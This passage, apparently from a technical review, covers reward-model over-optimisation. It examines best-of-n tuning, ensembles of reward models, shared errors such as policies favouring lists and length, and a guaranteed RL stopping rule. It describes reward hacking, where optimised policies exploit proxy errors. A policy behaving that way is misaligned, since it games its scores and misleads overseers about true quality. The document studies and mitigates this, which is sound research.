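|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | up | up | u | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Reward hacking | up | down | u − u⁹ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Reward "grokking" | down | up | 1 − u + u⁹ | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Immediate decline | down | down | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The theorem is too strong as stated. A counterexample is the reward-hacking example with a term u⁹⁹⁹ added, which makes the very highest-scoring answers good. The new r(u) is still bounded and never negative, but V(n) is about 0.50 at n = 3, 0.16 at n = 87 and 0.91 at n = 10,000, so it has both a peak and a trough. V(n) slopes upward at both ends, which would put it in the table's first row. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to r(u)(1/n + ln u), which changes with n.

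Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that, for best-of-n, V(n) never has more turning points than r(u). So if true reward rises with the percentile and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak, and it is safe to stop at the first n where one more candidate doesn't help. To prove this, they write the gain from an extra candidate as a weighted sum of the slopes of r(u), then apply a relative of Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes.

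### The procedure

For best-of-n, HedgeTune has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of answers and get a proxy score and a true score for each.
2. Rank the answers by proxy score and replace each score with its percentile.
3. Choose a trial value of n and add up r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ over the sample, multiplying by the gap between neighbouring percentiles. The sum approximates the integral above.
4. Adjust n until the sum is zero, using a standard root-finding method such as bisection. In the example the sum is about +0.037 at n = 2 and −0.013 at n = 4, so bisection closes in on 3.
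5. Round n to the nearest whole number.

The developer does this once and then uses the same n for new prompts.

A zero can also mark a trough. For the "grokking" example in the table, the procedure would return n = 3, which is the worst choice available. It is safer to calculate V(n) directly for every n of interest and pick the n with the highest value. This needs the same data and adds hardly any computation, because nearly all of the work is in getting the true scores.

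### Weaker selection from a larger pool

A developer can also keep n large and select less strictly. Soft best-of-n, which comes from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λs) for an answer with proxy score s. At λ = 0 every answer has the same chance, and as λ grows the method turns into ordinary best-of-n. (The original paper defines λ the other way round, so that small values mean strict selection.)

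Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. Developers can adjust μ more finely than n because μ can be any positive number. When proxy scores are percentiles, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that could give the same average score. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for the same optimal trade-off between score and divergence, so a developer can use Best-of-Poisson to try different penalties without training a new policy for each.

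But a method that gets a high proxy score efficiently doesn't necessarily get a high true reward. Best-of-Poisson's expected true reward is an average of V(n) over random values of n, so it can never exceed V(n) at the best single n. In the example with r(u) = u − u⁹, it reaches 0.48 at best, and soft best-of-n with a very large pool reaches 0.47. Both are far better than the 0.07 from best-of-100, but best-of-3 gives 0.50 and takes less compute.

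The theorem about turning points does not cover soft selection, as Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge, and they found soft selection harder to tune reliably. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports only "a modest mitigation" from soft selection in robots.

### Two tests

In the first test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the true rewards. They then built a proxy that matched these scores except among the top summaries, where a higher true reward meant a lower proxy score. The reversed portion ranged from the top 20% down to the top 5%. They measured success by how often the chosen summary's true reward beat a random summary's by at least 10%.

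Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson both improved and then got worse, and HedgeTune located their peaks. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ did 10% better than best-of-n from about n = 50. This is roughly where one would expect trouble, since 50 draws have a 92% chance of including an answer from the top 5%. However, the 10% gain is over best-of-n at the same n, not at its best n. The test also builds in the kind of error the procedure is designed for and provides a true score for every answer.

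In the second test, the proxies' errors arose from training rather than by design. The gold model was a reward model trained on human preferences. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons. Some proxies learned from clean labels and others from labels with 25% random errors. Each proxy then ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

Over-optimisation was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. In some runs the gold score fell from the start, so the best choice was to draw a single answer. In others it stayed flat or fell over small and medium values of n, then suddenly rose. When the gold score peaked, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the same height as best-of-n but then stayed nearly level as n grew, so a large n did less damage.

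The paper describes finding good settings for this test by an ordinary search over the possible values. The 800 prompts required about ten million gold scores, which are practical to collect only when the gold model is a computer program.

### Getting enough true scores near the top

Where the true scores fall matters more than how many there are. At n = 64, nearly half of best-of-n's choices come from the top 1% of answers as ranked by the learned model. If a developer has true scores for 1,000 answers to a prompt, only ten of them are in that top 1%. If each answer is either right or wrong, and about half of these ten are right, the estimated average for the group has a standard error of 0.16, large enough to hide a serious decline.

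Gui and colleagues give a limit on what such a sample can reveal. If two proxies have the same r(u) except in the top fraction δ, their values of V(n) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full range of true reward. An undetected problem in the top 0.1% can change the result by at most 1% of the range at n = 10, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. They advise never extending a rising curve beyond the number of answers in the pool. Adding more prompts reduces the noise but doesn't remove this limit, because 32 answers per prompt contain no information about the best of 1,000.

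A developer can make better use of a limited number of true scores by drawing many answers, ranking them all with the proxy, and collecting true scores mainly for those near the top. The sum in HedgeTune still works with this uneven sampling if each score is weighted according to the gap between its percentile and its neighbours'.

Gui and colleagues also tested how well a limit on n carries over to new data. On half of the data, they checked whether the proxy's four top-ranked answers were worse than average and, if so, chose a limit. They then tested whether the limit helped on the other half. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, failures were rare, and all involved writing code. Checking the top answers predicted where a limit would help about as well as measuring the proxy's overall ranking accuracy did.

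In a separate experiment with 256 answers per problem, four reward models showed no statistically clear decline in accuracy on two sets of maths problems when they were given both question and answer. One of them clearly failed when it was given only the answers. On the harder set, its best number of answers to sample, n, fell from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 accuracy had dropped 6 percentage points from its peak. So for many proxies the best n may be the largest the budget allows, but a developer needs true scores to identify the exceptions.

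### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, change the selection rule so that a large n does limited harm. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting model's answers. Ordinary best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model, so the mean squared error on its choices is at most nε², and the root-mean-square error is at most ε√n. If true reward runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, that limit is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1, the full range of the reward, at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss in true reward grows at about this rate.

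Drawing more answers also makes the pool more likely to contain a good one, and the best n balances the two effects. Even with the best n, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible rule would make it proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an error of ε = 0.001 would produce a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, gives an answer with proxy score s the weight

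w(s) = max{ (s − λ)/β, 0 }

The developer sets β, and the procedure calculates λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the candidates and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight. Answers that score below λ are never accepted, and above λ the probability rises linearly with the score. However many answers the developer samples, no answer's probability grows by more than a factor of about the largest possible reward divided by β. This guarantees a minimum true reward that doesn't fall as n grows. But the best β depends on ε and on how often the starting model gives good answers, so choosing it still requires some information about the true reward.

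Huang and colleagues compared the two rules with 8,192 candidates per question. On school maths problems, best-of-n lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6% with the smallest of four reward models, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many of the other differences were too small to be significant. The comparison favoured the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it but kept n at 8,192. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, on the same maths problems, another pessimistic rule kept improving as n increased, while best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell.

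Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the case against best-of-n. They point out that in the experiments of the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the pessimistic rule, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. They also argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure, since people usually judge answers by comparing them. If the aim is instead to beat a fresh answer from the starting model as often as possible, best-of-n with the right n is provably optimal. They also prove that, for this aim, the earlier pessimistic rule can be arbitrarily worse than the simpler rule of picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the candidates.

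For r(u) = u − u⁹, with percentiles as the proxy scores and very large pools for the last three rules, the best settings give:

| Rule | Best setting | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 3 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ ≈ 2.5 | 0.48 |
| Soft best-of-n | λ ≈ 3.5 | 0.47 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β ≈ 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Random choice from a top fraction | top 44% | 0.55 |

A different r(u) would change the order, and the gaps are small compared with the loss from a bad setting. InferenceTimePessimism gives only 0.21 with β = 0.005, and drawing more candidates doesn't improve it.

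### Good correlation and poor choices

These rules all choose among answers to the same prompt, but developers often check a proxy by its correlation with true quality across many prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can mislead. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, and its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with reference scores for the same answers. Yet choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

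Most of the agreement between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and these differences accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 but didn't make the judge any better at choosing between the other answers.

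The closest match to ordinary best-of-n was a pilot in which one model gave all the answers to a prompt. The overall correlation was 0.70, but selection recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. The 2.2% figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts, and the reference scores are only proxies for true quality.

Recovery, the share of the possible gain that a judge captures, directly estimates headroom. A developer whose judge recovers only 21% at n = 4 should probably look for a better judge before sampling a hundred candidates. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain requires a correlation of about 0.42 within each prompt. Among five judges tested on 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69% of the possible gain.

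GPT-5 performed poorly partly because it used only about 20 different scores, which left two-thirds of the pairs tied. Asking it to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although some very easy pairs inflated these figures. But when Landesberg compared the methods on four candidates with a fixed computing budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring.

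Ties also matter for HedgeTune, which assumes that every answer gets a different score. If a tenth of the answers to a prompt share the top score, best-of-n with a large n picks at random from that tenth, and drawing more answers changes nothing. Sriraman and Block also recommend picking at random from a top fraction of the answers, but here the coarseness of the judge's scores sets the fraction, which may be a bad one.

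## Stopping when several reward models disagree

A reward model will score an answer unlike any in its training data, but the score alone doesn't show whether it is reliable. One way to check is to train several reward models separately and compare their scores. Many different models fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well. Their scores agree on answers like those in the data, because the data constrain them there, but may differ on others. If the proxy score keeps rising while the models' scores drift apart, the policy has probably reached answers that the data don't cover. Robotics researchers apply the same idea to learned simulators, and protein engineers apply it to surrogate models.

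The toy design problem, in which the true value is 2x − x² and the engineer has only tested x between 0 and 0.2, shows how disagreement between models can warn of error and still understate it. Suppose five engineers each fit a straight line to slightly different measurements and get slopes between 1.9 and 2.1. Their predictions run from 0.19 to 0.21 at x = 0.1 and from 3.8 to 4.2 at x = 2. The spread has grown twentyfold, which is a useful warning. But the true value at x = 2 is zero, so all five predictions are wrong by about 4, although they differ by at most 0.4. Every line leaves out the x² term, and this *shared error*, a mistake that all the models make in the same direction, adds nothing to their disagreement.

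### A signal to stop or a part of the score

A trainer can use disagreement as a stopping signal by optimising against one proxy, or the average of several, and ending the run when the spread passes a threshold. The alternative is to build disagreement into the score, so that the policy earns less for answers the models dispute. Most of the experiments described here test the alternative. They combine the scores of an ensemble's members in three main ways:

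- *Mean*: the average score.
- *Worst case*: the lowest score from any member.
- *Variance penalty*: the average score minus λ times the variance of the members' scores.

Suppose all five members give one answer a score of 3, while another answer gets 6, 3, 3, 2.5 and 2.5. The second answer has the higher mean, 3.4 to 3. But its worst-case score is 2.5, and its score with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5 is 2.53, so the first answer ranks higher on both of these measures.

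Penalising disagreement between the reward models in the score makes disagreement less useful as a stopping signal, because the policy is then trained to keep it low. Low disagreement could mean either that the answers are good or that the policy has found errors the reward models share.

The spread between reward models' scores measures their disagreement only if the scores are comparable. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how answers to the same prompt differ, so adding 10 to all its scores for one prompt leaves its training loss unchanged. Two models could therefore rank every answer identically and still give scores 10 points apart. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero. A trainer could also subtract each model's average score for a prompt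 from its scores for that prompt before measuring the spread.

### Five proxies against one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeats Gao's experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs the experimenters reversed a quarter of its choices to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, usually with 44 million parameters each. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data.

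With best-of-n and up to 12,500 candidates, neither the worst case nor the variance penalty led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single proxy's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Some of that gap arose because the single proxies had gone past their turning points, so stopping them at the right n would have narrowed it.

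Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, scoring by the worst case and penalising variance across the reward models both reduced over-optimisation, but neither eliminated it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the remaining over-optimisation without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality. Four reward models worked better than three, but adding a fifth made little difference.

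The experimenters also tracked the variance between the reward models' scores during reinforcement learning, which comes close to testing whether disagreement can signal when to stop. When the policy optimised the mean score, the variance grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

The spread widened during optimisation, as a stopping rule requires. But it started much higher with noisy labels, so a fixed threshold chosen on one dataset could be badly wrong on another. A threshold set relative to the spread at the start of the run would be safer. Even a steady spread does not rule out over-optimisation, since the variance penalty kept the spread down but did not by itself prevent all of it.

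### Why the pretraining seed matters

All five of those proxies started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether sharing a pretrained model makes reward models too similar. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stick to the facts.

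The 25 models looked interchangeable on ordinary data. The largest Reddit models predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.4%, and the standard deviation between them was only 0.8 percentage points. They differed much more about the answers that one of them had selected. The table gives average scores for Reddit summaries when one of the largest models picks the best of 64:

| Model scoring the chosen summary | One candidate | Best of 64 | Gain |
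|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Another with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Another with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The gain was 89% as large when measured with reward models that had the same pretraining, and 76% as large with models that had different pretraining. A trainer who compared only models with the same pretraining would find that 11% of the gain was overstated, rather than 24%.

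Preference data are scarce compared with pretraining text, so fine-tuning probably mostly adjusts how a reward model weighs features it already has. Those features determine how it scores unfamiliar answers, and models that share their pretraining share the features, along with any blind spots. A new pretraining seed changes both the initial parameters and the sample of text used for training.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to judge summaries, starting every member from the same pretrained model. They treated another reward model's labels as the truth and measured how well disagreement between members, calculated as variance, predicted the ensemble's errors. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement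 to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random.

This is weak support for a stopping rule that relies on the spread for individual answers. But Gleave and Irving studied only summarisation and did not optimise a policy against their ensembles. A trainer also watches the average spread over many answers, which could be informative even if the spread for each answer is not. Eisenstein and colleagues found that as reinforcement learning went on, reward models agreed less about how to rank a policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

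The same differences carried over to ensembles. With the best of 64 Reddit summaries and the largest models, a bigger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time for a single proxy. This rose to 87.3% for the mean of five proxies with shared pretraining, and to 90.0% with different pretraining. Under reinforcement learning the differences could be much larger. These are the bigger model's scores on the assistant task when the smallest proxies guided training and the KL penalty was weakened:

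| Proxy | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Using reward models with different pretraining raised the peak and made optimising past it less harmful, but the policy still over-optimised. A separate judge not trained on the preference data detected more over-optimisation than the bigger reward model did. Checking a policy with a model trained on the same data as the proxies can therefore make the policy look safer than it is.

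### Mistakes that every member made

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at how the optimised answers had changed. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the answers were lists, both from policies trained on three of the five members and from the policy trained on the whole ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

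Averaging did not help, because the members all scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty well in borderline cases, where small differences between members change the result, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move the policy into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as the five straight lines did in the design problem.

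### How many members an ensemble is really worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection an ensemble loses when its members make similar errors. Suppose there are J members, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of J variances and J(J−1) covariances, divided by J²:

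v = σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J−1)/J )

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls to σ²/J. If they are identical, ρ is 1 and averaging achieves nothing. The *effective size* of the ensemble is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

J / ( 1 + (J−1)ρ )

Five reward models with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 have an effective size of 5/3, or about 1.67 independent models. Adding more models at the same correlation can't raise the effective size above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

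The variance also limits how much best-of-n can overstate the winner's quality. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the n candidates. If the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the largest one averages at most √(2v log n). The formula has the same form as the earlier ceiling on the gain available within a divergence budget, with log n in place of the number of nats. For ρ = 0.5 and 32 candidates it gives:

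| Members | Effective size | Bound on expected overstatement | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.63σ | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.28σ | 0.25σ² |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.04σ | 0.40σ² |
| 20 | 1.90 | 1.91σ | 0.48σ² |
| No limit | 2.00 | 1.86σ | 0.50σ² |

Five independent members would lower the bound to 1.18σ. With five members at ρ = 0.5, we can search about 320 candidates before the bound matches that of a single member with 32 candidates, whereas five independent members would let us search more than 33 million.

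A similar argument limits the loss from choosing the wrong candidate. The winner scored at least as high as the truly best candidate, so its shortfall in true quality can be no larger than the difference between their errors. On average, the loss is at most 2√(2v log n). Both bounds are conservative. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds also cover only a fixed number of candidates. They still hold if the search uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, provided that the errors still average zero and have light tails, but training a policy can easily violate that condition.

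Real models have highly correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to label the logical relation between two sentences, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gave the group an effective size of 2.18 independent models. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise this above about 2.6. Keeping only the best model from each family gave an effective size of 1.93, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different families. On a task closer to reward modelling, choosing the better of two answers, the nine models had an effective size of 1.99, and the best single model was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the majority vote.

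The sentence pairs also show how far to trust agreement. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority when at least one disagreed. Agreement is clearly informative, but the models were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs they agreed about, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli treats the most common human label as the truth, which is debatable when people disagree, but the effective size was only 2.67 even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

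### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

The effective size depends on the members' errors, and calculating an error requires knowing the true quality. It is tempting to estimate it from the scores alone, perhaps by treating strong disagreement as a sign of independence. Afrin and Shihab prove that this can't work without further assumptions. In plain steps:

1. Write member j's score for an answer as q + eⱼ, where q is the answer's true quality and eⱼ is the member's error.
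2. Pick any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero.
3. Imagine a second world in which the true quality is q + h and each member's error is eⱼ − h.
4. In that world, member j's score is (q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ, exactly as before.

Every score is the same in both worlds, and so is every average, spread or correlation calculated from the scores. The members' average error differs by h between the two worlds, but no analysis of the scores can determine which world is real.

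Suppose every reward model in an ensemble scores lists two points higher than ordinary prose. Lists may really be two points better, or all the models may overrate them by two points. The models agree equally well in both cases, and adding more models with the same preference doesn't help distinguish them.

The same level of disagreement between reward models can accompany very different errors in their average score. If the members' scores are on a common scale, disagreement averages σ²(1 − ρ)(J−1)/J. This and the variance of the average error add up to σ², so the members' error splits into a part that shows up as disagreement and a harmful part that survives averaging. Suppose five members have an average disagreement of 0.4. If σ² = 0.5 and their errors are independent, the variance of the average error is 0.1. If σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.6, which is six times larger.

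### What an outside anchor adds

An *outside anchor* is a measurement of quality that doesn't come from the ensemble, such as a human judgement, a test that runs the code, or a check against a known answer. It distinguishes the two worlds because q and q + h predict different measurements. In the example with lists, a trainer could ask people to compare some lists with prose versions of the same answers.

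If the anchor measures q + η, where η is random noise, each member's estimated error becomes eⱼ − η. The same noise enters every estimate, so it looks exactly like shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that it adds the variance of η to the estimated variance of the average error but leaves disagreement unchanged.

A second anchor can correct this. The trainer estimates the ensemble's average error once with each anchor and calculates the covariance of the two estimates. If each anchor's noise is independent of the other's and of the members' errors, the noise cancels and the covariance equals the true variance. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as the noise grew, while the estimate from two anchors stayed at 0.62.

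Reward models with independent errors are harder to find outside a simulation. Two models from different families may both overrate long answers, and using both as anchors would not reveal that error. Afrin and Shihab compared two such models and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which had no known answers to check the models against. A mechanical check and a human or learned judge are more likely to have independent errors, but many tasks have no mechanical check.

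### An audit on school maths

Maths problems have known answers, so Afrin and Shihab could measure how well ensembling worked. They tested all 31 possible combinations of five reward models from three families. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Afrin and Shihab reserved 120 of the problems for the final test.

With the average error on each problem subtracted, the full ensemble overstated the winner's score by 0.107 less than the average single model did. But it raised the share of correct choices by only 0.028, or about three problems in 120 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058). The ensemble therefore mainly made the winner's score less inflated, and only slightly improved the choice of winner.

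No rule for combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean, which chose a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement, and weighting the models by their error correlations each got 13. A more elaborate method meant to account for shared causes of error got 11, and the single model that had looked best on other data got 9. These differences are all within the margin of error. Perfect selection would have found a correct answer on 44 problems.

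Afrin and Shihab also tried to use measurements from outside anchors to compute a *certificate*, a guaranteed limit on overstatement and on the loss from choosing the wrong answer. They used 80 pairs of answers, with the known solutions as one anchor and a separate reward model as the other. The estimated error variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. In all 855 cases they tried, the guaranteed limit was no lower than the largest value the scale allowed. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs, and a developer with that many checked answers could use them to choose n directly.

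This audit is small. The generator got only 3% of its answers right, and 76 of the 120 test problems had no correct answer to select, which leaves little room for selection rules to differ. The audit also covers only one task and reward models of at most 7 billion parameters. The proof about shared error does not depend on scale, but the modest gains from ensembling might.

### Reading high and low disagreement

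For any one answer, let R be the average of the members' scores rⱼ and q the true quality. Then

average of (rⱼ − q)² = average of (rⱼ − R)² + (R − q)²

The left side is the members' average squared error, and the first term on the right is their disagreement. Since the last term can't be negative, the average squared error is at least as large as the disagreement, but the disagreement doesn't limit how large the error can be. If five members give scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their disagreement is 2. If the true quality is 3, the average score is correct and the members' average squared error is also 2. If the true quality is −1, the average score is too high by 4 and the members' average squared error is 18.

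When reward models disagree strongly, some of them must be badly wrong, as long as their scores are on a common scale. Their average score may still be right, because separate errors can cancel, and true quality may not have fallen. A sharp rise in disagreement during a run is a good reason to pause and measure the quality of the latest answers. If that isn't possible, stopping is the cautious choice, though it may give up some real gains.

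Low disagreement shows that the reward models' separate errors are small, but not that they have no error in common. On ordinary data, it is also some evidence that the models are right. Kohli's unanimous verdicts, for example, were right about nine times in ten. But optimisation favours answers that the whole ensemble scores highly, including those that exploit a shared error. Low disagreement is therefore not enough to justify continuing without an outside check.

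A trainer who can run only a few outside checks should use them on whatever has changed most about the answers. The shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found were all visible in simple statistics, such as average length, the proportion of answers formatted as lists, or the proportion of words in summaries that were numbers. Tracking these takes almost no effort, and people can then judge whether the longer summaries or extra lists are really better.

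## A stopping rule with a guarantee for reinforcement learning

None of the stopping signals described so far guarantees that the true objective is still rising. A policy can over-optimise within its KL budget, and the members of an ensemble can share a mistake. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove that a trainer can stop before the true reward falls, provided the trainer knows how much the proxy and the true reward could differ, measured as an angle.

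### Policies as points in a polytope

The setting is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, an agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses one of a finite number of actions. The state and action determine the agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

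η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

For both the proxy and the true reward, the policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in η.

The possible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions, because they are defined by linear conditions. No entry can be negative, and the discounted visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other steps. The corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. A point reaches a face when the policy stops taking some action in some state. Training a policy amounts to moving a point through the polytope in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

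### A robot with two rooms

Suppose a cleaning robot is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the hall at each step, whatever it did before. It can mop or wait in the kitchen, and vacuum or wait in the hall. Let x be the share of kitchen steps on which it mops and y the share of hall steps on which it vacuums. Every policy is then a point (x, y) in a square, and angles in the square are the same as in the space of full occupancy measures.

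The proxy pays 2 for mopping and 1 for vacuuming, which makes it the vector (2, 1). But the vacuum cleaner wakes the baby, so the true reward is (2, −1). The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, so the angle is about 53°. Training starts from random choices and follows the proxy uphill:

| Policy | Proxy reward, 2x + y | True reward, 2x − y |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0.5, 0.5) | 1.50 | 0.50 |
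| First face (1, 0.75) | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Corner (1, 1) | 3.00 | 1.00 |

On the first stretch the robot does more mopping and more vacuuming. The proxy is already wrong about vacuuming, but the gain from mopping outweighs the harm from vacuuming. At (1, 0.75) the robot already mops on every kitchen step, so it can raise the proxy further only by vacuuming more, which lowers the true reward.

In a larger problem the path meets many faces and turns at each one. Each turn points it further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also have been steeper than the earlier stretch, and steepest ascent would have taken it. As training continues and the path turns further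 from the proxy's direction, it becomes more likely to move against the true reward.

### The stopping condition

Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

( J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ) ) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

Here J₁ is the expected proxy reward, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and R₁ is the proxy's reward vector after a projection that removes any part that doesn't affect how policies are ranked. The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance on the next step. For the robot, it is 2.24 on the first stretch and 1 on the second. With θ = 53°, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79, so training stops at the first face, where the true reward peaks.

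To prove this, let α be the angle between the next step and the proxy. The true reward is at most θ from the proxy, so it is at most α + θ from the step. If that sum is no more than 90°, the step can't lower the true reward. If it is more than 90°, tilting the proxy by θ away from the step gives a possible true reward that the step would lower. The condition α + θ > 90° is equivalent to cos α < sin θ, and multiplying both sides by ‖R₁‖ gives the formula.

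This rule depends on the direction of the next step, whereas a divergence budget depends on the distance already covered. If the real angle is no larger than θ, the expected true reward never falls on any step the trainer accepts, though a single episode can still go badly. If the angle is larger, the guarantee no longer holds. The formula is the version to implement, because the paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality.

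The stopping point doesn't always have the best worst-case true reward of any policy in the run, although Karwowski and colleagues claim it does. For example, if the robot has three equally common rooms with proxy weights of 3, 2 and 1, and θ is 17°, the rule stops when the second room reaches its limit. Stopping there guarantees a gain of 2.47 over the starting policy, but training to the end guarantees 2.51. One possible true reward would fall during the rest of training, but it isn't the one that had gained the least by the stopping point.

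### What the guarantee costs

The rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the true reward would keep rising. In the two-room example, a true reward of (0.4, 2.2) is also 53° from the proxy. With that reward, stopping at the first face gives 2.05, while training to the corner gives 2.60.

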